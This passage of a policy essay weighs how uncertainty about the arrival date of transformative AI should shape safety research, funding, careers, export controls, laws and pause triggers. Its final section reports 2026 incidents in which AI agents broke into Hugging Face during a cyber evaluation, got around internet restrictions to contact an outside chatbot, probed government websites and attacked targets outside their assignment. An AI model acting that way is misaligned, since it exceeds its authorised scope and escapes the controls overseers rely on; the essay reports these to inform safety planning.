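An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI transforms the world in 3 years and an 80% chance that it does so in 12. Other people will have done 10 units of safety work by the early date and 100 by the late one. If each doubling of total work adds the same amount to the chance of success, an extra unit is worth about a tenth as much at the late date as at the early one. A quick project helps at either date, so its value is 0.2 × 1/10 + 0.8 × 1/100, or 0.028. A five-year project of the same size helps only at the late date, so its value is 0.8 × 1/100, or 0.008. To match the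 quick project, it would have to be 3.5 times as good, whereas the simple formula requires only 1.25 times.

Some people should still do slow work. In a forum comment, Ord uses the same assumption about returns to work out how a community should divide its effort. Work that has a 50% chance of becoming unnecessary should get half as much effort as equally important work that is sure to be needed, and work with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much.

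In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord described one reason to delay work on threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. He called it nearsightedness. People see distant threats poorly, so early researchers may work on the wrong threat, use the wrong method or do something that others would have done anyway. He thought specific research done early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

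Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. Changing a movement's direction does more good before it has gone far the wrong way, and training is useful for longer if it comes early in a career. Recruitment can compound, and Ord thought an hour of early recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has stages that must be done in order, though he was least sure how much that mattered. He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on strategy, training and recruitment, and leave most of the specific research until later.

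That conclusion rested on a survey in which experts placed most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away. A movement that grows by 15% a year becomes 66 times as large in 30 years, but only 5 times as large in 12 years and 1.7 times as large in 4. Ord's current median therefore leaves much less time for recruitment to enlarge the movement, and the decade he set aside for it has passed. His argument now favours specific research far more than it did in 2014.

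Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned the question into a formula. He compared safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with work aimed at "later", 20 to 70 years away. In his first model,

value of work for soon / value of work for later = (*p*ₛ / *p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ / *n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ / *r*ₛ)

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be, and *r* is the total work done by the time AI arrives. The formula includes total work because he assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. If so, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the effort.

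Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as one aimed at later AI, even though early AI was much less likely.

In his second model, work leads to more work. If someone adds 1% to all the work done so far and the field grows exponentially, the total stays 1% larger no matter when AI arrives. The date then drops out of the formula, and the ratio is *p*ₛ / *p*ₗ multiplied by the amount of past work on the later problem relative to the sooner one. The median estimate of that relative amount was 3, so the ratio is 0.66 and work on later AI is about one and a half times as valuable as work on sooner AI.

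Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither kind of work was vastly better, but slightly favoured more work to prepare for AI arriving early. He also suspected that people would avoid this work because they would seem to have wasted years of their lives if AI did not come soon, which was likely.

The individual estimates varied too much to support a firmer conclusion. The first model gives 0.15 with the lowest estimates for relevance and total work, and about 20 with the highest. The probabilities have also changed since 2015. Ord now puts more than half of his probability within 20 years, so the first ratio is above 1 for him. The other medians probably no longer hold, since the field has grown enormously, but if they did, both models would favour early AI.

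Forethought's research note gives reasons to resist that conclusion. With more time, people who work on AI safety could raise more money, train more researchers and understand the problem better. The date would also affect how good the future would be if AI did not seize control from humanity. Two researchers estimated this effect for full automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045. They estimated that the future would be 30–50% better with 2035 than with 2027, mainly because an early, fast transition makes it easier for a few people to take power. It would also be 55–90% better with 2035 than with 2045, because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by 2045.

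On those figures, a researcher who could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should work on the 2027 case instead if she could reduce it by more than about 1.5 points there. She would also need to weight each case by her probability for that date. Forethought thinks experienced people who can start immediately may well meet that condition, but that funders should aim nearer 2035, because money takes longer to use well. The researchers admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so the figures are less reliable than the distinction between people and money. An expert can change what she works on next week, but a billion dollars is of little use until somebody has built organisations that can spend it.

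### How fast a funder should spend

A funder who spends too slowly may still have most of her money when it can no longer help, but if she spends too fast, she may have nothing left for better opportunities. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for a single funder who wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

Each year the funder divides her money between safety research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Savings grow at first by 20% a year, which is how fast Cook and Corlouer estimated the effective altruism movement's wealth had been growing, and growth later slows to 8.5%. Research and influence both have diminishing returns. Influence also loses half its value in about three years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so spending achieves little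 at first, then a lot, then little again.

The table shows the best average annual spending rate for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's money. The easy, medium and hard cases assume a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

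Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time. The date matters most when the problem is hard. If the date is early, a funder has no time to save and must spend what she has, but if it is late, she does better to save until she can afford to spend at the level where extra money helps most.

In the medium case, the best spending schedule did 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year if the median date for AGI was 2030, but only 12% better if it was 2050. In the hard case with a median of 2050, the gain was under 2%. Spending 4% a year is therefore a much more serious mistake if AGI comes early than if it comes late.

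The high spending rates depend on confidence in an early date. When Cook treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results support spending somewhat faster than funders did in 2022, but not spending a third of the money every year.

The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he sometimes spent no more than five minutes on one. It leaves out most safety research paid for by others, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, especially for late dates. It also assumes that spending cannot delay AGI. A funder who saves for 2050 has to believe that the money will still exist then. The $32 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted as the movement's wealth included an estimated $17 billion that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried,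 whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published.

### A doctorate or a new research field

A doctorate delays a researcher's main work but may make her better at it for the rest of her career. Suppose the doctorate takes five years, she does nothing useful in that time, and her work has value only before transformative AI arrives. The table gives the average number of useful working years for three sets of equally likely arrival dates.

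| Years until transformative AI | Average if she starts work now | Average after a doctorate | How much more productive the doctorate must make her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 or 12 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 times |
| 3, 10 or 30 | 14.3 | 10 | 1.4 times |
| Not within a 30-year career | 30 | 25 | 1.2 times |

With the middle set of dates, there is a one-in-three chance that the doctorate is wasted, but it needs to make her only 1.4 times as productive to be worthwhile, because most of her expected working years come from the late dates whichever path she takes. She would need a smaller gain if she did useful research as a student, as many people do.

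The forum post *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* stresses personal fit, since doctorates can be extremely hard intellectually and emotionally. It also advises people to check first whether they can go straight into the work they want. Both points hold for any date. But the post acknowledges that if AGI comes early, it will probably come from today's methods, and the most advanced models are harder to study at a university than at a company. An early date therefore makes a doctorate less relevant as well as more likely to finish too late.

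The post's title is right for someone much better suited to one path than the other, but not for someone who finds the two about equally attractive, since the difference between 1.4 and 2.7 could easily decide her choice.

Founding a research field takes longer and can achieve far more. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments seek their advice. Ord also co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity and has gained more than 10,000 members in 17 years. He chose these examples knowing they had succeeded, so they show how much such projects can achieve but not how often they succeed.

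A research field that starts with 5 people and doubles every two years has 20 after four years and 320 after twelve. If its founder thinks AI is equally likely to arrive at either time, the later date accounts for about 94% of the expected number of researchers when it does. She should therefore judge the plan mainly by how well it would do if AI came late, then consider whether she has something better to do if it comes early. She can't put off the decision until she knows the date, because a field founded in 2034 will have had only four years to grow by 2038.

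### Export controls and delayed laws

A late date makes a book or a doctorate more valuable, but it might make American controls on chip exports to China harmful instead of beneficial. If transformative AI comes soon, the controls leave Chinese developers with less computing power at the time that matters. But they also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it would have had 13 years to do so. Ord thinks the controls may well have backfired by then. He says the White House considered this when drafting them but was focused on shorter periods.

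Suppose the controls would do good if transformative AI came before 2033 and harm if it came later. A government that cares only about this effect should keep them if

chance of an early date > harm if late / (benefit if early + harm if late)

If the early benefit and the late harm are equal, the chance has to exceed 50% to justify the controls. Kokotajlo's March forecast gave 63% before the end of January 2033, while Ord's gives less than 50%, so they would disagree about the policy. If the early benefit were three times the late harm, the chance would only have to exceed 25%, and both would probably support the controls.

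The harm may be smaller than this suggests, because China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022 and would have kept trying to catch up anyway. But if AI comes late, lifting the controls then would not undo the harm, because Chinese companies would keep the factories and skills they had acquired.

Legislatures have already passed some AI laws whose duties begin only in 2027 or 2028. How much the delay matters depends on what a law is for. A rule against biased hiring software addresses a harm that already occurs, so it is useful as soon as it takes effect, no matter when transformative AI arrives. But a requirement that companies report the first months of an intelligence explosion is nearly worthless if it takes effect after those months.

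If the duties of such a reporting law begin at the end of 2028, the law keeps about 73% of its value under Kokotajlo's March forecast and about 90% under Ord's. But the law concerns an earlier event than the ones they were forecasting. If Kokotajlo's group is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a duty to report on automated research will more likely than not miss the start of that research if the duty begins in January 2028.

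Legislators have a reason to delay a reporting law, because companies and regulators need time to agree on what a useful report contains. On Ord's forecast, each year of delay reduces the law's value by about 4% of the original, since he spreads a one-in-five chance over five years. On Kokotajlo's, the reduction is about 9% for years near his median. Better reporting standards from an extra year of work could easily make up for a 4% loss, and might make up for 9%. They can't make up for the law taking effect after companies have automated their research.

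### Choices that hardly depend on the date

Some decisions don't depend on the date because they are quick, cheap and useful whenever the change comes. Within months, a government could write a plan for what its ministries would do if AI suddenly became much more capable. Officials would need to update the plan, but it would be worth having whether they first used it in 2028 or 2045.

Other choices remain good if the forecast date is wrong, because people can redirect the results. According to Forethought's note, safety research aimed at an early date also builds a community of researchers, who can move to other problems if AI takes longer. Work aimed at a late date is less often useful if AI arrives early. For example, a recruitment programme for teenagers produces few researchers by 2028.

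A person's circumstances can also settle the choice. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggests that people at leading AI companies or in important government posts should concentrate on very early dates, and secondary-school pupils on later ones. A 16-year-old can do little about AI that arrives in 2028, whatever she studies, so she should choose the subject that would help most if AI came in the late 2030s or afterwards. This holds whether she thinks the chance of an early date is 10% or 60%.

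Delaney suggests that people with more freedom work towards the date by which they think there is a 30% chance of arrival. That is about 2033 on Ord's forecast and early 2029 on Kokotajlo's. He calls this very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their effect at every possible date. The rule may be good enough for choosing between a book and a quick report, but it would work badly for export controls, because what happens if arrival is late could reverse the decision.

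## Planning when the date is unknown

Someone who doesn't know the date still has to choose a plan, and different decision rules favour different plans. Suppose a foundation has a fixed budget to prepare for transformative AI. It could sprint, spending everything on work that produces results within two years, such as emergency plans and better security at AI companies. It could start a slow build of researchers and institutions, which won't help if transformative AI arrives before they are ready. Or it could split the budget between the two. The table gives invented scores for how much good each plan does if transformative AI arrives before January 2029 (early), during the next US presidential term (middle), or after January 2033, if ever (late).

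| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Expected value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4.57 | 9 |
| Slow build | 0 | 6 | 10 | 5.80 | 10 |
| Mixed | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.65 | 4 |

The expected values use the probabilities in Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast, which are 28% for early arrival, 35% for middle and 37% for late. Regret is how far a plan's score falls short of the best plan's score for the same date. The slow build's worst regret is 10, because it scores 0 if AI comes early, while the sprint scores 10.

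### Maximising expected value

The standard rule, maximizing expected value, is to multiply each score by the probability of its date, add up the results for each plan and pick the plan with the highest total. Here the slow build wins narrowly. The philosopher John Broome defends this rule for climate policy, where the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities either. According to *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022), he advises making a best guess at the probabilities and sticking with expected value, because the theory behind it is so well founded.

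The main objection is that the plan that scores best under best-guess probabilities may do badly, or even disastrously, under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. If the chance of early arrival is 35% and the chance of late arrival is 30%, the slow build falls to 5.10 and the mixed plan is best, at 5.65. With the middle chance fixed at 35%, the slow build is best when the early chance is below 29.5%, the mixed plan when it is between 29.5% and 40%, and the sprint when it is above 40%. Nobody can forecast transformative AI to within one or two percentage points. For the invented forecasters Ada, Ben and Cleo, changing only the pooling rule moved the combined chance of arrival by 2030 from 15% to 30%.

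Broome's side can reasonably reply that a wrong choice loses little when two plans score nearly the same. Choosing the mixed plan on Kokotajlo's probabilities loses 0.15 points, and choosing the slow build on the other set loses 0.55. The rule is also less sensitive to small errors in the probabilities for people with different forecasts. Someone closer to Ord, who puts 10% on early arrival, 20% on middle and 70% on late, gets 8.2 for the slow build and 5.8 for the mixed plan, so such errors won't change her choice.

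### Hedging through a portfolio

Hedging, like insurance, gives up some expected value to do better in the worst case. On Kokotajlo's probabilities, the foundation's expected score is 0.15 points lower with the mixed plan than with the slow build, but its score for early arrival is 6 instead of 0.

A portfolio can sometimes hedge without lowering expected value. If half the budget did half as much good, splitting it equally between the sprint and the slow build would score 5 for early arrival, 5 for middle and 5.5 for late. The expected value would be 5.19, halfway between those of the two plans, and no split could beat the better plan. The mixed plan scores higher than 5.19 because returns diminish. A foundation's first emergency plan, for example, is worth more than its tenth. The faster returns diminish, the less expected value the hedge gives up. The main objection to hedging is that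 returns can also increase with concentration. A small organisation that splits its staff between two jobs may do both badly, so it may be better for each organisation to specialise and for the field as a whole to hedge.

In his Forethought essay, Ord recommends that governments, civil society and academics hedge more against early arrival, because the world will be least prepared then. This means giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probabilities alone would justify. Part of the argument is ordinary expected-value reasoning, since work usually does more good where preparation is poor. If a planner's scores already reflect that, hedging further for the same reason would count it twice.

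Ord gives different advice to people who already work on making AI go well. He thinks they are hedging strongly against early arrival and may have begun to bet on it. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see the full range of work in the field, but he notices many more calls for work aimed at very early dates than at late ones. If he is right, the next person to join the field may do more good by preparing for a late date, even if she thinks an early one is more likely.

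Preparing for a late date also means preparing for a different world. Ord suggests that by 2035 a burst bubble could have ruined today's leading AI companies, China could have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's largest source of chips, and double-digit unemployment could have changed what voters want from AI policy. He therefore advises people who take late dates seriously to rely less on present details and to be slower to compromise their values to please current company and government leaders. A slow build that consists mainly of cultivating contacts at one AI company would probably score much less than 10 if such changes happened.

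### Choosing what does tolerably in every case

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed robust decision making for deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the probabilities or on what their actions would achieve. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan, use a computer model to test it under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. They then look for changes that would help the plan succeed under those conditions.

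In one example, RAND tested a Southern California water agency's 2005 plan, which ignored climate change, in 200 cases. In about 120 of them, the plan's costs, including the cost of shortages, were at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. Costs were high only when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, less of it seeped into the aquifers, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. The agency could then discuss that combination without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

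The same approach works for the foundation. Its board doesn't have to agree on a date to see that the slow build has a serious weakness, or that choosing it over the mixed plan makes sense only if the chance of early arrival is below about 30%.

A robust plan is one that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. If the foundation will accept any score of at least 5, only the mixed plan qualifies for every date. RAND's analysts often measure regret instead, and the mixed plan is also best by that standard, with a worst regret of 4. However, both results depend on choices that the method doesn't settle. If the foundation requires a score of 6, no plan passes for every date, and the mixed plan and the slow build each pass for two of the three. A plan's regret can also change when someone proposes another plan, even if nobody adopts it. Suppose a new plan would score 16 for middle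 arrival and 0 for the other dates. The mixed plan's worst regret would rise to 11, making it worse than the slow build, whose worst regret would be 10.

The main objection to robustness is that it may implicitly rely on probabilities. Preferring a plan that fails in 30 cases to one that fails in 120 makes sense only if the cases deserve roughly similar weight. If a planner tests her plan against arrival in 2028, 2038, 2048 and 2058, three of her four cases are late, which favours slow plans just as a forecast of late arrival would. Mogensen and Thorstad think the objection may have an answer, but they raise two further difficulties. It isn't obvious why a planner should seek a good-enough result in as many cases as possible rather than the best overall balance. The method is also too new to have a track record on policies whose effects take decades to appear.

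These objections count against using robustness as the only rule. They matter less if the foundation uses robustness to check which assumptions its preferred plan depends on, and how badly the plan would do if those assumptions were wrong.

### Plans that change as the evidence comes in

The other three approaches choose a plan once. An adaptive plan says what to do now, what to watch, and what to do differently if certain things happen. RAND worked out an early version for the US Army, whose long-range planning had relied on extending trends. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps:

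1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Find the ones that could fail within the period it covers. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives priority to "load-bearing" assumptions, whose failure would bring down the plan.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is weakening.
4. Take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
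5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

The slow build, for example, assumes that AI won't transform the world before its researchers finish training. A rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI would be a signpost. Supporting an international agreement to slow AI development would be a shaping action. Keeping part of the budget in cash, so that the foundation can switch to quick projects, would be a hedging action.

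Shell benefited from this kind of planning. Before it built an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, its planners noticed that the investment assumed high gas prices. Prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35% of its gas and oil from the Soviet Union, which might lapse if relations improved. The planners listed possible leaders who could bring about such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Shell cut the platform's cost and avoided buying oil fields at high prices. When oil prices fell, it bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. This is a single success, which Dewar and colleagues took from a book by Peter Schwartz, so it doesn't show how often such planning works.

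*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for planning a sequence of changes. The method was developed for Dutch water management, where a dyke that is high enough today may be too low in 2070. Each action has a tipping point, the conditions under which it stops meeting its objectives. A diagram resembling a metro map shows which other actions planners could switch to at that point, and which early choices would rule out later ones. Planners need only a rough range of dates for the tipping point. The method therefore suits AI policy, where experts can often agree on what would make a policy inadequate even though they disagree by decades about when that will happen.

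The Californian water agency's case gives a rough estimate of how much flexibility helps. RAND kept the 2005 plan's near-term actions but added a check every five years, when the agency would compare expected supply with demand and take corrective action if the gap passed a preset threshold. In the simulations, this change alone cut the number of high-cost cases from about 120 to about 30. But drought develops over years, and the agency could measure it. Checking every five years would be useless against an intelligence explosion that takes months.

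The main objection to adaptive plans is that they depend on clear signs and on people who respond to them. Dewar and colleagues describe a US Army exercise that looked for signs that the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's peacekeeper. Even seven UN missions in a row would not prove it. Shaping and hedging actions can also interfere with each other. Dewar and colleagues give the example of a person who meets a wild animal and tries to look fierce (shaping) while backing away (hedging). The retreat may provoke an attack. Similarly, a government that negotiates for a slowdown in AI while racing to build its own systems in case the talks fail may cause that failure. Dewar also accepts that no planner can foresee every way a plan might go wrong.

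### When it pays to wait

Waiting has option value if a planner may learn something that would change her choice while she can still act on it. Ord rejects waiting for experts to agree on a date because he expects them to agree too late for anything but crude responses. Someone who waits for certainty is therefore in effect choosing crude responses.

The foundation's scores support his view. If the foundation does nothing until January 2029 and AI has arrived by then, the foundation scores zero. If AI hasn't arrived, the foundation still won't know whether arrival will be middle or late, but the slow build is the best plan in both cases. It would then be choosing a plan it could have started more than two years earlier, and its expected value would be at most the same 5.80.

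A sign that may appear in time can be worth waiting for. Suppose a strong sign has an 80% chance of appearing within months if AI is coming early and an 8% chance if it isn't. If the foundation waits, then sprints if the sign appears and starts the slow build if it doesn't, the expected value is 7.72 before subtracting the loss from the delay. Waiting is therefore better than starting the slow build at once if that loss is less than about 1.9 points. For a weaker sign, with an 80% chance of appearing if AI is coming early and a 40% chance if it isn't, the loss must be less than about 0.6 points. The foundation could also avoid most of the delay by starting the mixed plan while it watches for the sign, then switching later.

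Dewar and colleagues base the decision about when to act on whether there will be warning that the assumption is failing. If there will be, it is safe to wait as long as the warning will come early enough for the action to take effect. If there will be no warning, it is safe to wait only if people can complete the action quickly after the assumption has failed. Otherwise the planner should consider acting now.

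A company can restrict access to a model within days, so it can wait until a test result is worrying before doing so. Founding a research field takes about a decade, and no proposed sign of a singularity can be relied on to appear ten years ahead, so waiting for a sign amounts to deciding not to found the field. A reporting law takes an intermediate amount of time, which legislators can shorten by drafting the law in advance. Toner and colleagues recommend "break-glass" plans of this kind for sudden jumps in AI's abilities. They also recommend measures that few people would regret if the jump never came, such as stronger defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks.

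### How to set a trigger

A trigger needs an indicator, a threshold, someone to measure it, and an action that a named person or body has the power to take. The threshold has to come from working backwards. If the indicator grows exponentially,

trigger value = critical value / 2^((time to act + delay in measuring) / doubling time)

Suppose a government wants a law in force before AI can complete tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours), at METR's 50% success rate. Passing the law takes 12 months, and measuring a new model takes two months. The table shows when the government should start, for each of METR's three doubling times.

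| Doubling time | Growth in 14 months | Time horizon at which to start |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 28-fold | 6 hours |
| 131 days | 9.5-fold | 18 hours |
| 196 days | 4.5-fold | 37 hours |

A faster trend requires a lower trigger, so a cautious government would use the fastest credible rate and accept more false alarms. The choice of rate no longer matters here, because GPT-6 Astra, with a horizon of about 40 hours, had passed all three thresholds by September 2026. A government that started then would probably have been late even if the slowest trend held.

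Indicators also differ in how persuasive they are. Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, distinguish signposts in the environment, such as sea level, from signposts of performance, such as flood damage. Sea level is closer to the cause and usually gives earlier notice. Flood damage has many causes and comes late, but it is often more convincing because it concerns what the authorities are responsible for. Haasnoot and colleagues judge a signpost by whether it is measurable, timely, reliable, convincing to those who have to act, and connected to an institution that can act. AI time horizons are fairly timely but unconvincing, while a serious accident would be convincing but late.

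Planners can decide in advance to take small steps at early signs and larger ones at later signs. When the Dutch water authorities saw indications that the sea might rise faster than their scenarios assumed, they commissioned research and left the plan unchanged. Early signs of an intelligence explosion could similarly trigger an audit, and stronger signs could trigger a pause.

Someone also has to measure the warning signs. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies could report detailed indicators privately to the government and publish less sensitive ones. Participants with government experience told them that companies were fairly willing to share information informally, and warned that strict legal duties might put lawyers in charge of what companies disclose.

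### What AI companies did in 2026

Leading AI companies have written triggers into their safety policies, and several were tested in 2026. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models' capabilities, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

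The change is defensible, because a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful rival takes its place, and a condition the company means to honour is better than a promise it would break under pressure. But the change makes the trigger much weaker. Competition is usually closest when AI is advancing fastest, so the condition is most likely to rule out a pause when one would matter most. The episode also shows that a company can repeal a trigger it wrote for itself. A government that planned to rely on Anthropic's pledge would have needed to treat it as a load-bearing assumption and watch the company's policy revisions as a signpost.

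OpenAI's trigger concerned hacking, for which its Preparedness Framework sets a "High" and a "Critical" level of ability. In February the company treated a model as High for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra and had paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full abilities.

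This trigger changed what OpenAI did. The company acted when it could no longer rule out the danger, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating, and accepted delays and restrictions as a result. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. This requirement was weak because it left the company to decide what was adequate when it already had a valuable model waiting. OpenAI had time to settle the standard in advance and have outsiders review it, since about seven months passed between the first High rating and the Critical one.

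Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The result shows why a Critical rating matters, but it doesn't measure how well the filters work when they are on.

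Other pauses followed accidents. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, another agent got around its internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

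The companies were therefore willing to stop, even after Anthropic had weakened its pledge, but often because harm had already occurred. Waiting for harm works when accidents are small enough to learn from, but it would not work for an accident that nobody could reverse. OpenAI also said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so outsiders have no way to test whether it restarted too soon. A trigger for a pause should come with a measurable condition for ending it.

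OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October is a better example of acting before harm occurs. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Even a late warning came in time because the company tested the model before release and could cancel the release at once.

The trigger closest to an intelligence explosion is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR's November estimate for Anthropic ranges from well below that threshold to well above it, so nobody can say with confidence whether the company has crossed it. Anthropic could adopt the standard that OpenAI applied in August and act once it cannot rule out that it has crossed the threshold. Given METR's range, that standard would already require Anthropic to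 act.
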